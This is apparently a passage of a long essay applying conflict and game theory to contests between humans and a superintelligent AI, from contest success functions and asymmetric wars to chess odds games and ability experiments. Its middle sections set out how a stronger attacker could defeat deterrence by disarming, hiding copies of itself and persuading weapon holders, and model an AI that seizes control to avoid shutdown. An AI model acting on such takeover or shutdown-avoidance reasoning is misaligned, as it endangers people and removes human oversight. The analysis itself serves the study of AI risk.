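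Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2006), in *Economics of Conflict*, review another derivation, in which the choice between the ratio and difference forms depends on how luck affects performance. Each side's performance in battle combines effort and luck, and the better performance wins. If luck adds or subtracts an amount unrelated to the size of the forces, the difference form follows for a suitable distribution of luck. Losing a supply truck is luck of this kind, and it matters much more to a platoon than to an army of a million. If luck instead multiplies effort, the ratio form can follow. A bad plan is an example, since it can ruin a force of either size. Conflict would thus look the same at higher levels of capability if most luck were like the bad plan. Garfinkel and Skaperdas knew of no attempt to estimate these functions from real conflicts.

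Hirshleifer thought the ratio form suited a battlefield with no hiding places, where both sides were well informed and their weapons never lost effectiveness. He thought the difference form suited conflicts in which the loser had refuges, information was poor, and the winner grew tired or distracted. A side that makes no effort against an opponent that makes some loses everything in the ratio form, but keeps something in the difference form because the victor has trouble finding and taking all the spoils.

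Surrender and peace can therefore be equilibria in the difference form. In one of Hirshleifer's examples, k is 0.04 and the prize is worth 400 to one side and 100 to the other. The side that values it more puts in about 66 units of effort, and the other does best to put in none and keep 7 percent of the prize. If the prize is worth 100 to both, neither makes any effort and each gets half. If it is worth more than 100 to both and k is unchanged, peace is no longer an equilibrium, because the first unit of effort gains more than one unit of value. In the ratio form, neither surrender nor peace is an equilibrium. If neither side made any effort, either could take the whole prize with the slightest effort.

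An ASI that could search every refuge and never got tired would bring a conflict closer to the conditions for the ratio form. Humans who gave up would then have less reason to expect the ASI to overlook some of what they had.

### The paradox of power

The contest functions take effort as given, but the weaker side can choose to put a larger share of its resources into fighting. Hirshleifer (1991) argued in *The Paradox of Power* that poorer contenders often do this and so gain ground on richer ones.

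In a simple version by Garfinkel and Skaperdas, each side divides its resources between producing goods and fighting. Everything the two produce goes into one pool, and they fight over it under the ratio form. Suppose m is 1, and one side has 100 units of resources while the other has 50. In equilibrium, each puts 37.5 units into fighting, which is three quarters of the poorer side's resources. Together they produce 75 units, and the poorer side can expect as much of this as the richer one, 37.5 units. But it would have had 50 if neither had fought and each had kept what it produced.

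The poorer side fights harder because it has little to produce with and much to capture. When m is 1, it can catch up with the richer side only if it starts with more than a third of the richer side's resources. If it starts with 20 units against 100, it puts everything into fighting and can expect to end up with about 29 units, compared with 42 for the richer side. This reduces the richer side's lead from five to one to about 1.4 to one.

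The paradox fails when fighting is decisive enough, meaning that a small advantage in effort nearly guarantees victory. With m at 5 and the same resources of 20 and 100, the poorer side can expect about 6 units and the richer side 62, so the richer side's lead grows from five to one to almost ten to one. These results depend only on the ratio between the two sides' resources, so they stay the same if both become a thousand times richer.

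Durham, Hirshleifer and Smith (1998), in *Do the Rich Get Richer and the Poor Poorer?*, tested the model on 279 people in 24 laboratory experiments. Play was much closer to the selfish equilibrium than to the cooperative outcome that would have earned the group more, and the results supported the paradox. Players who faced the same partner in every round cooperated somewhat more.

The sides can also differ in ability rather than resources, and the model gives opposite results for productivity and fighting effectiveness. Suppose that both sides have equal resources and m is 1, but one is four times as productive. That side gives up four times as much output for each unit it puts into fighting, so it fights less, and its rival wins two times out of three. Suppose instead that the sides are equally productive, but one is a hundred times as effective for each unit it puts into fighting. The weaker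 side then puts in ten times as many units and still wins only one time in eleven. An AI that was only better at making things might therefore be vulnerable to determined humans, while one that was equally superior at fighting would not be.

### Wars between unequal powers

Weak states sometimes defeat strong ones. Arreguín-Toft (2001), in *How the Weak Win Wars*, studied wars from 1800 to 1998 in which one side was at least five times as powerful as the other. The weaker side won nearly 30 percent of them, and won more often over time. Arreguín-Toft measured power as population multiplied by the size of the armed forces, and halved the stronger side's total because strong states usually have commitments elsewhere.

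The political scientist Andrew Mack argued in 1975 that the strong lose such wars because they have less at stake. A weak state fights for survival, while the public or elite of a strong state eventually tires of a war it doesn't need to win. Arreguín-Toft accepts that this happens but doubts that power predicts resolve. Britain, for example, went to war with two small republics in southern Africa in 1899 because it believed its hold on India, and so its empire, depended on the outcome.

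Arreguín-Toft explains the outcome by the two sides' strategies. The stronger side wins quickly if both attack each other's forces directly, but if the weaker side avoids battle and wears down its opponent's will, the war drags on and the stronger side may give up. A reading note by the French Ministry of Defence (2013) reproduces the figures from Arreguín-Toft's later book, which extends the data to 2003. The stronger side won 76.8 percent of the 151 wars in which both sides took the same approach, direct or indirect, while the weaker side won 63.6 percent of the 22 wars in which they took opposite approaches.

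These percentages imply that weaker sides won about 49 wars, about 35 of them when both sides took the same approach. Choosing the opposite approach may greatly improve a weaker side's chances, but it accounts for only a minority of these victories. The figures also leave out weak states that gave in without a war, so they are of little use for estimating how often weakness leads to defeat.

These wars are even weaker evidence about gaps in intelligence, because people planned and fought them on both sides, and a state with fifty times the population does not have generals fifty times as clever. The weaker side could understand its enemy, surprise it and judge when its patience was running out. Guerrillas also need places to hide, a population that will support them and an enemy that shows some restraint. Arreguín-Toft notes that guerrilla war can bring losses too great to bear when the invader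 wants to destroy the population itself. The US defense secretary Robert McNamara concluded in 1967 that breaking North Vietnam's will would have required something close to genocide. An ASI that did not care about humans would not be reluctant to go that far, and it would have no public at home to tire of the war.

### Disarming, hiding and persuading

A much more capable opponent might avoid retaliation altogether by undermining the conditions that make a threat effective. One way is to disarm the weaker side before it can respond. The state with 100 warheads was safe because they were unlikely to all fail together. If there is a 20 percent chance that the attacker has found a flaw that disables all of them at once, the chance that none survives rises from 0.6 percent to about 20 percent. Building more warheads of the same kind would not help, but keeping several kinds with separate controls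 might.

Retaliation also requires the victim to know that it has been attacked and by whom. An engineered disease might look natural, and a power grid failure might look like an accident or the work of a rival state. The threat of retaliation is weaker if the attacker keeps copies of itself in places the victim does not know about, because destroying the copies the victim can find does the attacker less harm.

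An attacker could use persuasion to weaken the other side's will to retaliate. It could tell the people in charge of the weapons that using them would kill millions and restore nothing that was lost, which might well be true. It could also turn them against one another, or talk them into disarming years before the attack. Automatic retaliation would make last-moment persuasion harder, but it would give the attacker another system to subvert and could start a war by accident.

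Modest success in several of these areas could be enough to make deterrence fail. In the earlier example, the attacker would gain 10 units and could expect 25 units of harm. If it halves both the chance that weapons survive and the chance that anyone uses them, and has a one in two chance of escaping blame, the expected harm falls to about 3, which is less than the gain.

Greater ability in the stronger side helps deterrence in one way. Wars can start because an attacker wrongly believes that its victim will not fight back, and a more capable attacker should make this mistake less often. Genuine threats would then deter it more reliably, but bluffs, which weak states sometimes depend on, would work less often.

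A side that could overcome every threat would have what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for complete world domination. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, doubt that the first country to build AI with at least human ability in every area would gain such an advantage. But they warn that belief in this advantage could be enough to start a preventive war, as in Fearon's model of a rising power.

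### When fear of attack brings it about

*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) models a similar danger between humans and a single AI. The AI earns 1 unit of reward for each period it runs. Humans shut it down with probability p per period, after which it earns nothing. It can instead seize control once, losing an amount C, and then run forever. The discount factor γ measures the AI's patience, as δ did in Thompson's cases.

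An AI that cooperates can expect 1/(1 − γ(1 − p)), and one that takes over can expect γ/(1 − γ) − C, where γ is the AI's patience and C is the harm it suffers by fighting. If γ is 0.99 and p is 1 percent, cooperating is worth 50.25 and taking over is worth 99 − C, so the AI fights if C is below 48.75. Humans can deter it by making C larger, but the harm required grows quickly with the AI's patience. If γ is 0.999 and p is still 1 percent, C has to be above about 908.

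If p is zero, cooperating is worth 100, and the AI does not fight even when C is zero. Its only motive for seizing control is therefore the risk that humans will switch it off. When γ is 0.99 and fighting would lose it only one period's reward, a shutdown chance of just over one in 10,000 per period is enough to make it fight.

Saklakov then models this as a game. Humans either trust the AI or pre-empt it by trying to shut it down, and the AI either cooperates or fights. Both do well under peace, where humans trust and the AI cooperates. The worst outcome for humans is trusting an AI that fights, while shutting down an AI that would have cooperated loses its benefits. If the AI would lose by fighting when humans trust it, peace is an equilibrium. If it would gain, humans who understand this will pre-empt, so peace is not an equilibrium. Saklakov says the same of an AI that would neither gain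 nor lose, which goes slightly too far. An indifferent AI has no reason to switch from cooperating to fighting, so peace remains an equilibrium, though a fragile one.

Conflict can still happen when peace is possible. Suppose humans get 10 if they trust an AI that cooperates, −100 if they trust one that fights, 0 if they shut down one that would have cooperated, and −20 if both sides attack. They do better to shut the AI down if they think the chance that it will fight is above one in nine. An AI that expects to be shut down may have nothing left to lose by fighting, so the humans' fear of an attack could cause one.

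The fear can also build gradually, because the AI's incentive to fight depends on how likely it thinks a shutdown is. An AI with a γ of 0.99 that would lose 20 by fighting values taking over at 79. If it expects a 0.1 percent chance of shutdown per period, cooperating is worth about 91, so it cooperates. If humans grow suspicious and raise that chance to 1 percent, cooperating is worth about 50, so it fights. It switches from cooperating to fighting at about 0.27 percent. Saklakov keeps the incentive fixed in the game but notes that expecting an attack would increase it.

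An AI that cared enough about people would not fight at any of these probabilities. Humans might still shut it down if they could not tell that it was safe, and Saklakov argues that it may be too hard to check a large system's incentives exactly.

The model also assumes that a takeover always succeeds. With γ at 0.99, p at 1 percent and C at zero, if a failed attempt led to immediate shutdown, the AI would fight only if its chance of success was above about 51 percent. Humans who could not threaten serious harm might still deter the AI by keeping the outcome uncertain, as long as they did not make it expect an attack.

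In this model, promising never to shut the AI down would remove its only reason to fight. But an AI that wanted the land and energy humans use could gain by attacking even if it felt safe.

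## Whether extra reasoning power buys the same advantage at every level

Models of conflict usually treat strength as weapons, resources or effort, but an ASI's main advantage over humans would be thinking better and faster. Extra thinking can decide the result, make no difference or even hurt the player who does it, depending on the game. Game theorists have studied the effects of extra thinking with very simple machines, and computer scientists have studied them with board games.

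### Predicting a simpler player

A finite automaton is about the simplest machine that can play a repeated game. It has a fixed number of states, one of which is the starting state. Each state has a move and a rule for choosing the next state based on what the other player just did. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, a two-state automaton can cooperate in state 1 until the other player defects, then move to state 2 and defect forever. The number of states measures how complex a strategy is, because the current state is all that the automaton remembers.

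In *Repeated Games with Finite Automata* (1991, final version 1993), Ben-Porath asked how large an automaton must be to exploit a smaller one in a zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss. A simple case is matching pennies. Both players show heads or tails, and one player, the predictor, wins a dollar if the coins match and loses a dollar if they don't. Someone who tosses a fair coin each time breaks even on average against any opponent. An automaton cannot toss coins as it plays, but its designer can toss a coin 1,000 times beforehand and give it 1,000 states that play the results in order and then repeat them.

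A larger automaton could win by storing the whole list, but otherwise it gains very little. Its state at the start of the list determines how it will guess from there, and any way of guessing is right about half the time. The chance that a given way of guessing gets at least 600 out of 1,000 tosses right is about 1 in 7 billion. An automaton with a million states has at most a million ways of guessing, so the chance that any of them does this well is at most about 1 in 7,000. Ben-Porath proved that as both automata grow, the larger one's advantage disappears unless its size grows exponentially with that of the smaller one. In *Complexity and Effective Prediction*, Neyman and Spencer (2008) found that predicting nearly every move of an automaton with k states in matching pennies takes about 2ᵏ states.

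A fixed ratio between the two sizes is therefore worth less at higher levels. Suppose the larger automaton has a million times as many states as the smaller. If the smaller has 10 states, the larger has 10 million, which is far more than 2¹⁰, or 1,024. If the smaller has 1,000 states, the larger has a billion, while 2¹⁰⁰⁰ is a number with more than 300 digits. The larger automaton can predict its opponent in the first case and gains almost nothing in the second. (The theorems describe what happens as the automata grow without limit, so the first case is only an illustration.)

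Counting states makes the smaller automaton seem simpler than it is, so this result is less encouraging for the weaker side than it looks. A machine that can store any list of 1,000 tosses needs 2¹⁰⁰⁰ states, one for each possible list, but only 125 bytes of memory. The smaller automaton also has a list of 1,000 tosses built into its design, which the count of states leaves out. Measured by states, an ordinary computer is exponentially larger than a 1,000-state automaton. Neyman and Spencer also cite a result that a player with no limits can predict a k-state automaton if the game lasts much longer than k log k rounds, which is about 10,000 rounds when k is 1,000.

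A person who wants to be unpredictable to an ASI should thus not rely on a complicated habit. Fresh coin tosses are safer, since no amount of memory helps predict them. The fugitive choosing among three bridges can roll a die, and even an ASI will then wait at the right bridge only one time in three, unless it can see where the fugitive is heading.

### Cooperation between players that cannot count

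If two players know that they will play the prisoner's dilemma exactly 100 times, backward induction leads them to defect every time. Neither can respond to a defection in the last round, so both defect then. That leaves no reason to cooperate in round 99, and the same reasoning carries back to the first round. Restraint breaks down in the same way in a chain of civilizations that all know their rank.

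Abraham Neyman showed in *Bounded complexity justifies cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma* (1985) that limits on the players' complexity can restore cooperation. To cooperate for 99 rounds and defect in the last, a player has to keep track of the round, and an automaton with fewer than 100 states cannot count that far.

Neyman's *Cooperation, Repetition, and Automata* gives the exact result. For any whole number k, if the number of rounds T is large enough and both automata have between T^(1/k) and Tᵏ states, there is an equilibrium in which each player's average payoff is within 1/k of the payoff from mutual cooperation. With Hofstadter's payoffs and k = 10, each player averages within 10 cents of the full 3 dollars a round. The difficulty of counting rounds explains only part of this, because the theorem also covers automata with far more than T states, which could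 keep count.

Cooperation fails again once both automata exceed a certain size, which grows exponentially with the number of rounds, T. The equilibria are then the same as for players without limits, who always defect. Two equally capable players could thus go from cooperating to defecting because both had become more capable. Hofstadter guessed that something similar would happen in Wolf's button game, but here it is a theorem. Playing more rounds can offset the change by raising the size at which cooperation fails.

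### When the simpler player does better

A player with no limits on its reasoning can work out what an automaton does and then choose the best reply to it. Gilboa and Samet (1989), in *Bounded Versus Unbounded Rationality*, proved that this strategy is dominant (best whichever automaton the player faces) when the automata are "connected", meaning they can get from any state to any other. They also found that the simpler player can sometimes exploit this to blackmail the stronger one.

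A seven-state automaton for Hofstadter's version of the prisoner's dilemma defects until the other player cooperates, and then cooperates once. If the other player also cooperates in that round, the automaton starts again. Otherwise, it defects five times, whatever the other player does, and then starts again.

| What the stronger player does | Its average payoff |
|---|---|
| Always defects | $1.00 |
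| Defects only when the automaton cooperates or is punishing it | $1.43 |
| Always cooperates | $1.50 |

The stronger player does best by always cooperating, and the automaton then earns an average of 4 dollars a round. The automaton gains because it does not adapt and its opponent does, like the weaker predictor who names 9 and leaves the other player 1. This advantage also depends on the stronger player having to keep playing, since it would leave if it could earn 2 dollars a round elsewhere. Humans would also struggle to use this advantage against an ASI, because they can adapt and the ASI would know that.

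Blackmail is possible only when both sides can gain something. Gilboa and Samet showed that in zero-sum games, the stronger player can hold any automaton down to the payoff it would get if its opponent knew each of its moves in advance.

Learning how an automaton behaves can also be dangerous. The automaton that defects forever after one defection is not connected, and a player who defects once to test it loses its cooperation for good. Fortnow and Whang call such strategies vengeful in *Optimality and Domination in Repeated Games with Bounded Players*. A more intelligent player may be better at guessing that an opponent is vengeful, but it cannot confirm this by experiment without losing the opponent's cooperation.

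Fortnow and Whang also describe an automaton that defects until its opponent plays a secret sequence of moves, after which the opponent can exploit it freely. For a 40-move sequence, the automaton needs only 41 states, but every search method would fail to find some sequence in the first trillion rounds. More intelligence does not help, because the automaton's earlier play reveals nothing about the sequence. In matching pennies, the number of rounds needed to exploit an automaton grows much more slowly with its size. A predictor can win a dollar in any round by guessing correctly, so the automaton cannot reward or punish the predictor's earlier moves.

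Against some opponents, a best reply exists but no computer program can play anything close to it, even after a period of learning. One such opponent uses a strategy for the prisoner's dilemma that a computer can carry out efficiently.

### Twice the computing power

In board games, researchers can change how much a player thinks and keep everything else the same. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) did this with Hex, in which two players take turns placing tokens on a diamond-shaped board and the first to connect their own two sides wins. The players were versions of AlphaZero, a program that learns by playing itself and uses a neural network to guide its search through possible moves. Jones trained about 200 networks on boards from 3×3 to 9×9, saved 2,800 snapshots of them at different stages of training, and had each pair of snapshots for the same board size play 1,024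 games.

Over a wide middle range of computing power, a Hex player trained with twice as much as its opponent won about two thirds of the games, on every size of board. Jones notes that a much simpler game gives the same result. Each player draws one random number for each unit of computing power it has, and the highest number wins, so a player with twice as many draws wins two times out of three. These odds follow the ratio form of the contest success function with m equal to 1. Within this range, Hex therefore resembles Hirshleifer's battlefield without hiding places, where multiplying both sides' efforts by ten leaves their chances of winning the same.

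The line Jones fitted is slightly steeper. Each tenfold increase in computing power added about 500 Elo rating points, where a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning. This corresponds to an m of 1.25, so a player with ten times the computing power would win about 95 percent of games instead of 91 percent.

More training could also make up for less search during the game. A program with ten times as much training needed only about a fifteenth as much search per move to play equally well. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) describes later work in which Neumann and Gros found similar gains from computing power in Connect Four and Pentago. These results support the idea that the advantage is the same at every level, but for programs of the same design that play small games with fixed rules. They are weaker evidence about a gap between two different kinds of mind.

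### Perfect play as a ceiling

In Hex, the regular gains from more computing power stop at both ends of the range. A program with too little power plays no better than at random, and doubling a tiny amount has no effect. Once a program plays perfectly, more power cannot improve it. Jones's best programs reached perfect play on every board, matching the results of a program known to play perfectly.

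The computing power needed for perfect play grew sevenfold with each increase in board size, while the minimum needed to improve on random play grew fourfold. From the 3×3 board to the 9×9 board, the power needed for perfect play grew about 118,000 times and the minimum about 4,100 times, so the range in which extra power helps became about 29 times as wide. A player with twice its opponent's computing power could win two games out of three on a large board but have no advantage on a small one.

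Tic-tac-toe shows why no intelligence can get past such a ceiling. Backward induction from the finished boards gives the result of every position under best play, and the empty board is a draw. In a drawn position, the player to move always has at least one move that keeps the draw and none that wins against correct replies. If the first player opens in a corner, for example, the second can keep the draw only by taking the center. A player who always keeps the draw can never lose, even to a superintelligent opponent, because that opponent has only the same nine squares and every move it can make leads to a draw or to its own defeat.

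A ceiling on skill protects the weaker side only if that side can reach it. Chess is probably a draw with perfect play, and the best programs often draw with one another, but human players fall too far short of perfect play to benefit. If the real world has a similar ceiling, it might make ASIs equal to each other but leave humans far below them.

### How many pieces a chess program can give up

Chess programs beat people so easily that a close game requires the program to start without one of its pieces, a handicap called giving odds. The size of the handicap that makes the game close is a rough measure of how much skill is worth in resources.

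An older program, Komodo Dragon, played three matches against grandmasters in which it started each game without one of its knights. It won 3 games, drew 8 and lost 10. The Leela Chess Zero project then trained a network specifically for games with this kind of handicap, known as odds. An ordinary program looks for the best move against a strong opponent, which is little help in a position that a strong opponent would win anyway. Leela Chess Zero's *Fine tuning Lc0 network for odds games* (2024) reports that the new network won 14 games, drew 2 and lost 2 against the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman at knight odds, with 15 minutes per player and 10 seconds added for each move.

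In faster games the program can give up more. Kaufman reports in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* that grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura lost 14 to 2 at knight odds and 9.5 to 4.5 at rook odds. In 2026 the project offered a prize to the first titled player to beat a version that gave up its queen in exchange for only a knight. According to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026), several grandmasters tried, and only Jeffery Xiong finished ahead, 20 to 14. The program often steered for closed positions, where its opponents struggled to win without giving material back.

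Slower games help the human considerably. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) compares the program's results at rook odds in fast and slow games. The last column gives the program's performance rating, which is the Elo rating that matches its results.

| Time for each player | Opponents | Average rating | Program's wins, draws and losses | Program's performance rating |
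|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move | Grandmasters in the world's top 50 | 2714 | 39, 11, 9 | 2909 |
| 90 minutes, plus 30 seconds a move | 17 players in Jerusalem | 2166 | 18, 8, 5 | 2321 |

The program played at fast speed in both cases, so the difference of about 600 points comes mostly from the humans' extra time. Over 40 moves they had about 25 times as long to think, or roughly 430 points for each tenfold increase in thinking time. That is close to Jones's figure for Hex, although the two scales are not strictly comparable. Many of the players in Jerusalem were also young and probably better than their ratings.

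The project estimates that in slow games, an extra rook gives a player rated about 2400 an even match against the program, and an extra knight does the same for a player rated about 2600. The best grandmasters should therefore still win with an extra knight if they have hours to think. The grandmaster Joel Benjamin agreed to play eight knight-odds games at classical speed (*Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin*, 2025). Blass (2025), in *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match*, quotes a score of 4 to 3 in Benjamin's favor with one game left, so the program could at best draw the match.

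More resources can thus make up for a large gap in skill, but only if the weaker side makes very few mistakes. Nobody in Jerusalem won at rook odds with an accuracy score below 97 percent, and some players lost with scores above 90. The head start players need has also grown as programs have improved. An ASI that thought thousands of times faster than people would leave people short of time, like the players with three minutes on the clock.

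### Problems that are hard for everyone

A weaker player may also be able to set a problem that the stronger one cannot solve. Fortnow and Santhanam (2009), in *Bounding Rationality by Discounting Time*, study a game in which Alice names a whole number and Bob wins if he finds its prime factors. In standard game theory Bob always wins, because an ideal player finds the factors at once. In practice, Alice can quickly multiply two large primes and name the product, and Bob may have no fast way to factor it.

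To model this, Fortnow and Santhanam reduce each player's payoff by a small fraction for every step of computation. A player with a faster computer loses a smaller fraction per step, because each step takes less time. Alice then has a winning strategy in some equilibrium exactly when factoring is hard on average for numbers that she can generate quickly. The result requires these fractions to be polynomially related for the two players, which roughly means that Bob's speed is at most a fixed power of Alice's. For example, Bob could perform a trillion operations per second to Alice's million, since a trillion is a million squared.

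Alice can win because she chooses the size of the problem. Suppose that every 20 extra digits made a number ten times as hard to factor. She could offset a millionfold increase in Bob's speed by adding 120 digits, which would hardly slow her down. If both became a million times faster, she could add far more than 120 digits, so increasing both sides' power by the same factor would favor Alice, the weaker side.

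All of this depends on factoring being hard. If a fast method exists and Bob finds it, using longer numbers will not protect Alice, and a large enough quantum computer would provide such a method. The argument also applies to any other calculation that is easy to do but hard to reverse, such as those used in encryption. But humans cannot easily tell whether a problem is hard for every agent or only for agents like themselves. Their failure to find a fast method is much weaker evidence about what an ASI would find than about what other humans would find.

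Extra reasoning power can also do little for either side. In another of Fortnow and Santhanam's games, whoever names the larger whole number wins a pot of money. In ordinary game theory this game has no equilibrium, since any number can be beaten by a larger one. If the payoffs shrink as the players compute, there is an equilibrium in which they spend so long writing enormous numbers that the pot is worth almost nothing to them. If both players were faster, they would write longer numbers and gain no more.

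### Situations without fixed rules

In noughts and crosses, the drawing strategy works only if the stronger agent competes through its moves alone. It might instead distract the other player, change the rules or take the prize by force. Encryption has a similar weakness, because an ASI that could not break a code might steal the key or persuade someone to hand it over. These limits protect the weaker side only where it can block such alternatives, as with the locked box that opens when both sides have paid.

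Chaos is a harder limit to get around. Suppose that small errors in a weather forecast double every two days. Making the measurements a thousand times as precise would then extend the forecast by about 20 days, however good it was before. Extending it by a year would require measurements about 10⁵⁵ times as precise. An ASI might forecast next week's weather much better than people do and still have almost no advantage in forecasting a particular day next year. Controlling the weather might work better than predicting it, but that takes resources as well as intelligence.

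Those who think people act far less well in the real world than is possible point out that it has vastly more possible situations and actions than chess, which people have studied for centuries and still play badly compared with machines. People also often see afterwards that they could have done much better. On this view, humans handle the real world about as well as small children play their third game of chess, when they still forget some of the rules.

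However, hindsight is weak evidence for this, because a choice that turned out badly may have been the best one given what anybody could have known at the time. Also, a single wrong move can lose a chess game, but real situations are often more forgiving, and many slightly different plans may work about as well as the best one.

The value of a small advantage also depends on how often the two sides compete. A side that wins 55 percent of individual contests has a 55 percent chance if a single contest decides everything. If the contests are independent, it has about an 84 percent chance of winning most of 101 and more than a 99.9 percent chance of winning most of 1,001. An ASI with a slight edge over humans would therefore be more likely to win a long series of small contests than a single decisive one.

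## What experiments show when players of unequal ability meet

A slight edge adds up over many contests only if the more capable player can use it. Experimenters can test this by pairing players of unequal ability and recording what each does and earns. They measure people's ability with reasoning tests and AI models' ability with ratings or benchmark scores. In both cases the gap is in reasoning, because the experimenters set each side's moves and resources.

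### How many steps ahead people think

The level-k model describes how deeply people reason about one another. The usual example is a game in which everyone names a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two thirds of the average wins. A level-0 player does not think about the others and names 50 on average. A level-1 player expects the others to average 50 and names 33, two thirds of that. A level-2 player expects the others to name 33 and names 22, and so on. The only Nash equilibrium is for everyone to name 0, and reaching it this way would take infinitely many steps.

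Taking more steps of reasoning is not always better. If the other two players in a group of three name 33 and 22, a player who names 0 loses, because the target, two thirds of the average, is about 12, and 22 is closer to it. Naming 15 would have won. A player does best by thinking one step further than the others, so the player has to judge how many steps they will take.

Gill and Prowse (2016), in *Cognitive Ability, Character Skills, and Learning to Play Equilibrium*, gave 780 students at the University of Arizona a 60-question test of reasoning about visual patterns, and classed the top half of each session as high scorers and the bottom half as low scorers. The students then played ten rounds in fixed groups of three, with a target of 70 percent of the average and a prize of $6 a round. Some groups contained only high scorers, some only low scorers, and the rest were mixed. All players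 knew whether each member of their group was a high or low scorer.

In the first round, high and low scorers chose almost the same numbers, 42.9 and 43.6 on average. Their play diverged as they learned. In the last two rounds, all three players chose 0 in 29 percent of cases in the high-scoring groups, 15 percent in the mixed groups and 13 percent in the low-scoring groups. In mixed groups, high scorers earned $3.56 more than low scorers over the ten rounds, about $21.78 compared with $18.22. The two types chose nearly the same numbers on average, so the high scorers must have earned more by choosing the right number at the right time rather than by generally choosing lower numbers.

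Gill and Prowse then estimated how many steps of reasoning the players took. In their version of the model, a level-0 player copies the average from the previous round, a level-1 player chooses 70 percent of that average, and a player at each higher level chooses 70 percent of the number chosen one level below.

| Average level | In groups of their own kind | In mixed groups |
|---|---|---|
| High scorers | 1.97 | 1.76 |
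| Low scorers | 1.63 | 1.52 |

High scorers reasoned about a fifth of a step further when all their opponents were also high scorers. Low scorers showed no clear adjustment, since their level was only slightly lower against abler opponents and that difference could be chance. In the mixed groups, about 60 percent of high scorers moved up a level during the game, compared with 28 percent of low scorers. Gill and Prowse conjecture that the low scorers lost motivation as they fell behind.

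Only the more able players adapted to their opponents, as we would expect if stronger players understand weaker ones better than weaker players understand them. But the two sides differed by an average of only 7 questions out of 60, and this game rewards only outguessing the others.

Even the high scorers thought only about two steps ahead, whereas restraint in a chain of 100 civilizations breaks down only if they reason through nearly 100 steps. Chess players have more practice at thinking ahead, and researchers have tested them on the centipede game, in which two players take turns either stopping to take the larger part of a growing sum or passing. By backward induction, the first player should stop at once, though both would earn more by passing for a while. Gill and Prowse describe two field experiments with tournament players. In the first, 69 percent stopped at once, including every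 grandmaster. In the second, a close replication, 4 percent did, none of them grandmasters. Evidently, players who can carry out backward induction will not necessarily act on it.

### Intelligence and cooperation in repeated games

Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2016), in *Intelligence, Personality and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, studied games in which both players can gain, unlike the guessing game, where one player wins at another's expense. The study had 792 participants in all. In its prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation pays each player 48 points a round and mutual defection pays each 25. If only one player defects, the defector gets 50 and the other gets 12. After each round the game continues with a probability of 0.75, so players don't know which round will be the last and cannot use backward induction.

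The experimenters put high and low scorers on a reasoning test in separate sessions, without telling them why. Both groups cooperated at similar rates at first, but the rate then rose to between 80 and 90 percent among high scorers and stayed at about 40 percent among low scorers. This is evidence that strategic reasoning changes with the level of intelligence, because the payoffs were the same in both groups and the players in each were fairly evenly matched. The pattern is also the opposite of the one in Neyman's theorem, in which larger automata stop cooperating. Neyman's players know when the game will end, and those with greater reasoning power can use that knowledge in ways that undermine cooperation.

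Mistakes explain much of the difference in cooperation between low and high scorers. Low scorers defected more often right after both players had cooperated, which gained them 2 points. If the partner then defected for the rest of the game, they lost 23 points a round for an average of three more rounds. In a stag hunt, where breaking an agreement brings no immediate gain, the two groups cooperated equally well.

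When Proto and colleagues lowered the chance of another round to 0.5, cooperation was low in both groups, apart from one unusual session, so high scorers were not simply kinder. A defection that led to permanent retaliation would still have gained a player 2 points and then lost them 23 on average, so the high-scoring groups, like the low-scoring ones, missed a benefit they could have had by cooperating.

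In a second experiment, Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2022, *Intelligence, Errors and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*) had 214 people in Heidelberg play the same prisoner's dilemma, about half in sessions that separated high and low scorers and half in mixed sessions. Low scorers playing among themselves cooperated about 22 percent less often than people in mixed sessions over the first 20 games and earned about 5.6 points less. High scorers playing among themselves cooperated about 10 percent more often than the mixed groups over the same games and earned about 2.5 points more. After that, the difference between high-scoring and mixed sessions was no longer significant, but the low-scoring sessions stayed behind. Mixing therefore helped the weaker players more than it hurt the stronger ones. In the mixed sessions of the earlier experiment, the earnings of high and low scorers had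 converged by the end, which Proto and colleagues took as a sign that the abler players were not exploiting the others.

However, the more able players did become harsher in groups of mixed ability, where they were less likely to resume cooperating after a partner had defected. Proto and colleagues explain this with a model in which strategies are automata and less able players more often lose track of the state they are in or choose the wrong move. As such errors become more common, forgiving strategies do worse and players shift towards harsher ones, with permanent defection at the extreme. In other experiments, by contrast, players became more lenient when they could not observe each other's moves reliably or when the experimenter sometimes changed a move at random. This may be because punishing a partner cannot make the partner more careful if the partner did not cause the error.

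This model predicts less forgiveness when the weaker player makes more mistakes. But that player's error rate depends on how hard the game is for that player, not on the opponent's ability, so a wider gap does not by itself predict less forgiveness. A player that can follow a simple agreement without slips gives a much more capable partner no more reason to be harsh than it gives an equal partner.

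Players in these two experiments did not know their partners' scores. In *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues told players the scores, and cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma fell. Abler players trusted their partners less when they knew those partners had scored lower. The experiment also included the battle of the sexes, a game in which two players prefer different outcomes but would both rather have either one than fail to coordinate. When the game is repeated, they can take turns getting the outcome they prefer. When the two outcomes differed only a little in value, disclosure disrupted coordination because abler players tried to force their preferred outcome.

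Knowing about a gap in ability can therefore cause harm that the gap alone does not, and humans and an ASI would certainly know about the gap between them. The abler players' distrust may have been partly reasonable, since low scorers break agreements by mistake more often, but those mistakes do not explain why the abler players tried to impose the outcome they preferred.

### When stronger AI agents bargain with weaker ones

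Experiments with AI agents can cover a wider range of ability and many more games. In *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions*, the broadest study of unequal bargaining, Zhang, Chen and colleagues ran more than 5,000 games with over 30 language models. They measured capability mainly by a model's rating on LMArena, a site where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. They also varied how much text a model could generate while reasoning, the number of agents (up to ten), and how far the agents' interests conflicted.

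The agents played three games, each over several turns of conversation. They divided a set of items in one, negotiated the terms of a treaty in another, and decided together which shared projects to fund in the third. More capable agents increased the total value the parties got from an agreement and also took more of that value from weaker agents. Play changed from fair to exploitative within the range of models that Zhang and colleagues tested.

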